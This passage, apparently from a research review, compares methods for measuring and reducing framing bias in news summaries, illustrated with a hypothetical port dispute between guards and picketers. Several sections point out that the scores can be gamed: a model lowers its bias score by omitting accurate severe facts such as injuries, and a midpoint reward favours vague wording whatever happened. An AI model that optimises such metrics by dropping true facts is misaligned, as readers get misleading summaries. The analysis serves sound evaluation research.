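The score somewhat reflects the bias people notice. When Lee and colleagues showed annotators 50 pairs of summaries and asked which was more biased, the annotators' majority choice matched the score 80% of the time. But a model can also lower the score by leaving out accurate severe words.

Suppose an expert summarises the port dispute as "Inspectors found that guards used excessive force in a clash that injured 14 people." The articles also report two fractures, and the word list gives "fractures" a valence of 0.2 and an arousal of 0.7. A model that mentions the fractures scores 0.7 worse than one that leaves them out, although they are among the most important facts in the story.

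If the expert does mention the fractures, the formula ignores the word, so a model can include it without a penalty. Lee and colleagues designed the formula this way so that a summary could use a word like "riot" where the expert had. But the formula doesn't penalize a model for omitting the fractures either, because deleting a word never makes the score worse. An empty summary gets a zero, which is the best possible score.

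Researchers therefore also report how many words a summary shares with the expert's. A blank summary scores badly on this measure, but "excessive" counts no more than "port". A model could omit "excessive", the inspectorate's key word, and its score would barely change.

### Three ways to train for neutrality

Later methods added other goals to imitating the expert. Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, trained BART to minimise

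*L* = *L*_summary + λ × *L*_polarity

*L*_summary measures how badly the model predicts the expert's summary. *L*_polarity measures how badly it predicts a right-leaning article from a left-leaning one about the same event, and vice versa. The number λ sets the weight of this second task. Training in both directions is meant to make the model focus on what the two articles share.

The best version cut the arousal score from 2.53 to 1.78. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the experts' summaries, also fell, from 12.05 to 9.31, but a measure of similarity in meaning hardly changed. Annotators who compared its summaries with the earlier model's found the new ones less biased 53% of the time and equally biased 23% of the time.

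A summary can improve in this way and still omit facts, as one of the paper's examples shows. Three headlines covered Donald Trump's visit to a church in 2020. The left-leaning and centrist ones reported tear gas, and the right-leaning one reported that the church had burned in riots. The expert's headline mentioned the "dispersal of protesters". The best model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests". Bang and colleagues praise it for replacing "riots" with "protests", but it also dropped the tear gas, which two of the three headlines reported, and kept the fire, which only one reported. In the port dispute, a similar summary might replace "brutal attack" with "clash" and omit the injuries.

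Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, instead gave the model a map of the events in the articles. Their system finds each event, labels any moral judgement the article makes about it and records which events caused, preceded or formed part of others. It also links mentions of the same event across articles to show which events all three articles report and which appear in only one. The summariser receives this map as a table of text, a set of numbers or both.

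With both, the arousal score of a small Llama 2 model fell from 2.81 to 2.46, overlap with the experts' summaries rose, and human ratings for avoiding invented content rose from 68 to 84 out of 100. The map is unreliable, though. The program that labels moral judgements scored only 41 out of 100 on F1. And an event that only one side reports isn't necessarily slanted. If only a union newspaper mentions the fractures, the company's supporters may have chosen to leave them out.

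The larger gains for GPT models may have come mostly from imitating an example. GPT-3.5's arousal score fell from 5.52 to 3.62 when Lei and Huang asked it to work out the relations between events before summarising. But that prompt also included a worked example with a neutral summary, and the example alone lowered the score to 4.08, about three-quarters of the full drop.

The human ratings also give a reason to distrust the arousal score. GPT-4's plain summaries scored 5.34, nearly twice the Llama model's 2.81, but people rated GPT-4's wording almost as neutral (81 out of 100, against 83 for Llama). They also judged that GPT-4 kept the important content much more often (97 against 74). Some of GPT-4's high arousal score probably came from including facts that the smaller Llama model left out.

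Liu and colleagues started from a finding about emotional intensity, that left-leaning articles used slightly more arousing language than centrist ones. Their training method doesn't use word scores, however. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text, and one of its goals is to minimise

|similarity(*S*, *L*) − similarity(*S*, *R*)|

*S* represents the articles the model is about to summarise, and *L* and *R* represent left-leaning and right-leaning articles from a separate collection. Another goal is to move *S* closer to the expert's summary and away from *L* and *R*. Both goals affect how the model represents its input, so neither directly controls whether it writes "clash" or "attack".

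The gains over Lee and colleagues' best model were small. On a version of the arousal measure that counts only words expressing an attitude, the total fell from 1.81 to 1.72, compared with 1.48 for the experts. Requiring a text to be equally similar to both sides is a weak test, since a text unrelated to the dispute might pass it.

### A separate summary for each side

Another approach is to summarize each side's view separately instead of writing a single neutral account. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, gave models about ten mixed passages of left-leaning and right-leaning American political commentary and asked for one summary of each side's view. For the port, the result might be "The union condemns a brutal attack by guards" and "The company regrets a scuffle at the gate."

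This is one of the few studies of summaries to measure something close to strength of wording. Political science students rated whether each summary matched the intensity of the source passages, for instance by using "praises" instead of "supports" where the source's view was strong. They rated one-sided summaries on 80 topics, half from each side. GPT-4o averaged 3.2 for intensity, Mixtral 3.0, Mistral 2.5 and the human-written summaries 2.9. GPT-4o's summaries were almost twice as long as the human ones, at 34 words against 18, which gave it more room to show how strongly each side felt.

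Deas and McKeown also tried to measure intensity automatically, by comparing the arousal of emotive words in the summary and the source. The results barely correlated with the students' ratings (0.09 for left-leaning summaries and −0.02 for right-leaning ones). An arousal score may help to find the more biased of two quite different summaries, but it seems nearly useless for checking whether a summary is as strongly worded as its source.

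The models also took more of their wording from passages near the start of the input, so a union leaflet might influence the summary more if the user pasted it in before the company's statement. They took less from passages with very many or very few emotive words, as human writers did to a lesser extent. The angriest testimony about the guards might therefore have the least effect on the summary of the union's side.

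Separate summaries let each side keep its own severity words, and readers can see which side chose them. But the format has no natural place for the inspectorate, and it can make a well-supported account look no better than a baseless one. Adding a third sentence for official findings would solve much of this.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model treat opposing political subjects consistently. They began with a list of 38 techniques that can slant a text while it still appears objective. Several concern the choice of words:

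| Device | Possible example from the port |
|---|---|
| Connotation | The company "advocates" but the union "demands" |
| Euphemism and its opposite | Guards "restrain" pickets but pickets "assault" guards |
| Reporting verbs | The company "stated" but the union "alleged" |
| Uneven hedging | Pickets "threw bottles" but guards "may have used batons" |
| Presupposition | "The guards' failed attempt to keep order" |
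| Scare quotes | The union's "injured" members |

The list also includes grammar that hides who did something, such as "injuries occurred" instead of "guards injured picketers". A summary could use several of these devices without any exaggerated adjectives.

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 1,000 prompts. Half had the form "Tell me about" a controversial topic. For each of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers, one subtly slanted to the left and one to the right. During training, Gemini placed each of the model's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the midpoint between the samples, and also judged whether it was useful. The reward was

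reward = balance × usefulness

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 for balance, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. A substantive answer gets 3 for usefulness, an evasive one 1 and a broken one 0. Multiplying the two scores keeps the model from scoring well through balance alone. A balanced, substantive answer gets 12, a balanced but evasive one 4 and a substantive but strongly slanted one 3.

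The other prompts were questions about how good or bad a policy or person was, and the model received a higher reward for answering directly than for hedging or refusing. Phan and colleagues included both types of prompt because training only for balance would encourage evasive answers, while training only for helpfulness would encourage the model to adopt whatever slant a user asked for.

| Model | Symmetry of wording | Helpfulness |
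|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored these results and was not the judge used in training, so the results don't just reflect training to satisfy one judge. With three other judges, the trained model's symmetry score ranged from 45% to 60%, but it was still the highest each time. Training also raised the model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test from 82% to 98%.

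Training therefore didn't make the model less useful on these measures. But "helpful" here meant answering a political request directly, and the judges scored hedging as unhelpful, even though a summary sometimes needs to keep a hedge, such as the "may" in "may have used batons". The judges also didn't check whether the answers were true, and none of the tests asked the model to summarise an article.

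The main difficulty in applying this method to disputes is that it favors the midpoint. If the two sample answers about the port said "brutal attack" and "scuffle", the highest reward would probably go to something like "clash", even if footage showed guards beating people on the ground. Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone and targets only the contested gap between left and right. In a dispute, though, the company can widen that gap by denying what the footage shows.

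### What each method improves

These methods mostly serve different standards of fairness, so a better score on one can mean a worse summary by another.

| Method | Standard it mainly serves | Likely fault at the port | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to keep the conflict | Neutrality, through attribution | Omits the inspectorate's finding | Not reported |
| Even-handedness prompt | Parity | Vague about both sides | Claude Opus 4.7 |
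| Imitating expert summaries | Neutrality | Copies the experts' omissions | BART-large |
| Polarity loss | Neutrality | Drops the injuries | BART |
| Map of events | Neutrality | Treats a fact from one side as slant | LED, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Equal similarity to both sides | Neutrality | Puts the account halfway between the parties | BART-large |
| Separate summaries | Fidelity to each side | Has no place for a finding | Ten models, including GPT-4o |
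| Consistency training | Parity | Rewards "clash" whatever happened | Qwen3-14B |

None of these methods directly optimises accuracy, because none compares the summary's wording with the best available record. Several remedies from earlier sections aim at fidelity instead, including listing an article's charged words, relaxing the KL penalty for emotional words and choosing the draft closest to the writer's stance.

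Suppose readers rate an article's description of the guards' conduct at 80 for severity and its description of the pickets' at 40. A model's first summary scores 70 and 40. Developers could then try to improve it in three ways:

| Version | Guards | Pickets | Mean absolute drift | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 70 | 40 | 5 | −10 |
| Emotive words deleted | 50 | 35 | 17.5 | −25 |
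| Both sides described alike | 50 | 50 | 20 | −40 |
| Article's wording restored | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting emotive words would improve the arousal score, but it would more than triple the drift and favour the guards, because more of the severe words described their conduct. Describing both sides alike looks the fairest but has the largest party gap. Restoring the article's wording fixes both the drift and the party gap, but if the inspectorate's evidence justifies a score of only 60 for the guards, the summary becomes 20 points too harsh on them instead of 10.

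Developers could train a model on severity directly, by penalising

mean absolute drift + μ × |party gap|

where μ sets the importance of treating the parties evenly. Imagine one summary that softens both sides' conduct by 10 points and another that softens only the guards' by 10. The penalties are 10 for the first and 5 + 10μ for the second. If μ is below 0.5, training favours the summary that is closer to the article overall. If μ is above 0.5, it favours softening the pickets' conduct as well, just to keep things even. Developers would also need a penalty for leaving acts out, or the model could avoid drift by saying nothing, and a judge that rates severity reliably.

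Most of the evidence comes from old or small models. The training methods for neutral summaries used BART, LED and Llama 2, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and consistency training has results only for Qwen3-14B. Claude Opus 4.7 is the most recent model with a reported test of an intervention, and that intervention was a prompt. Newer models may follow detailed instructions better, which would make prompts like the draft specification more useful than these results suggest. Developers could test this easily by giving a current model the same articles with and without the five rules and asking readers to rate the severity words in both sets of summaries.
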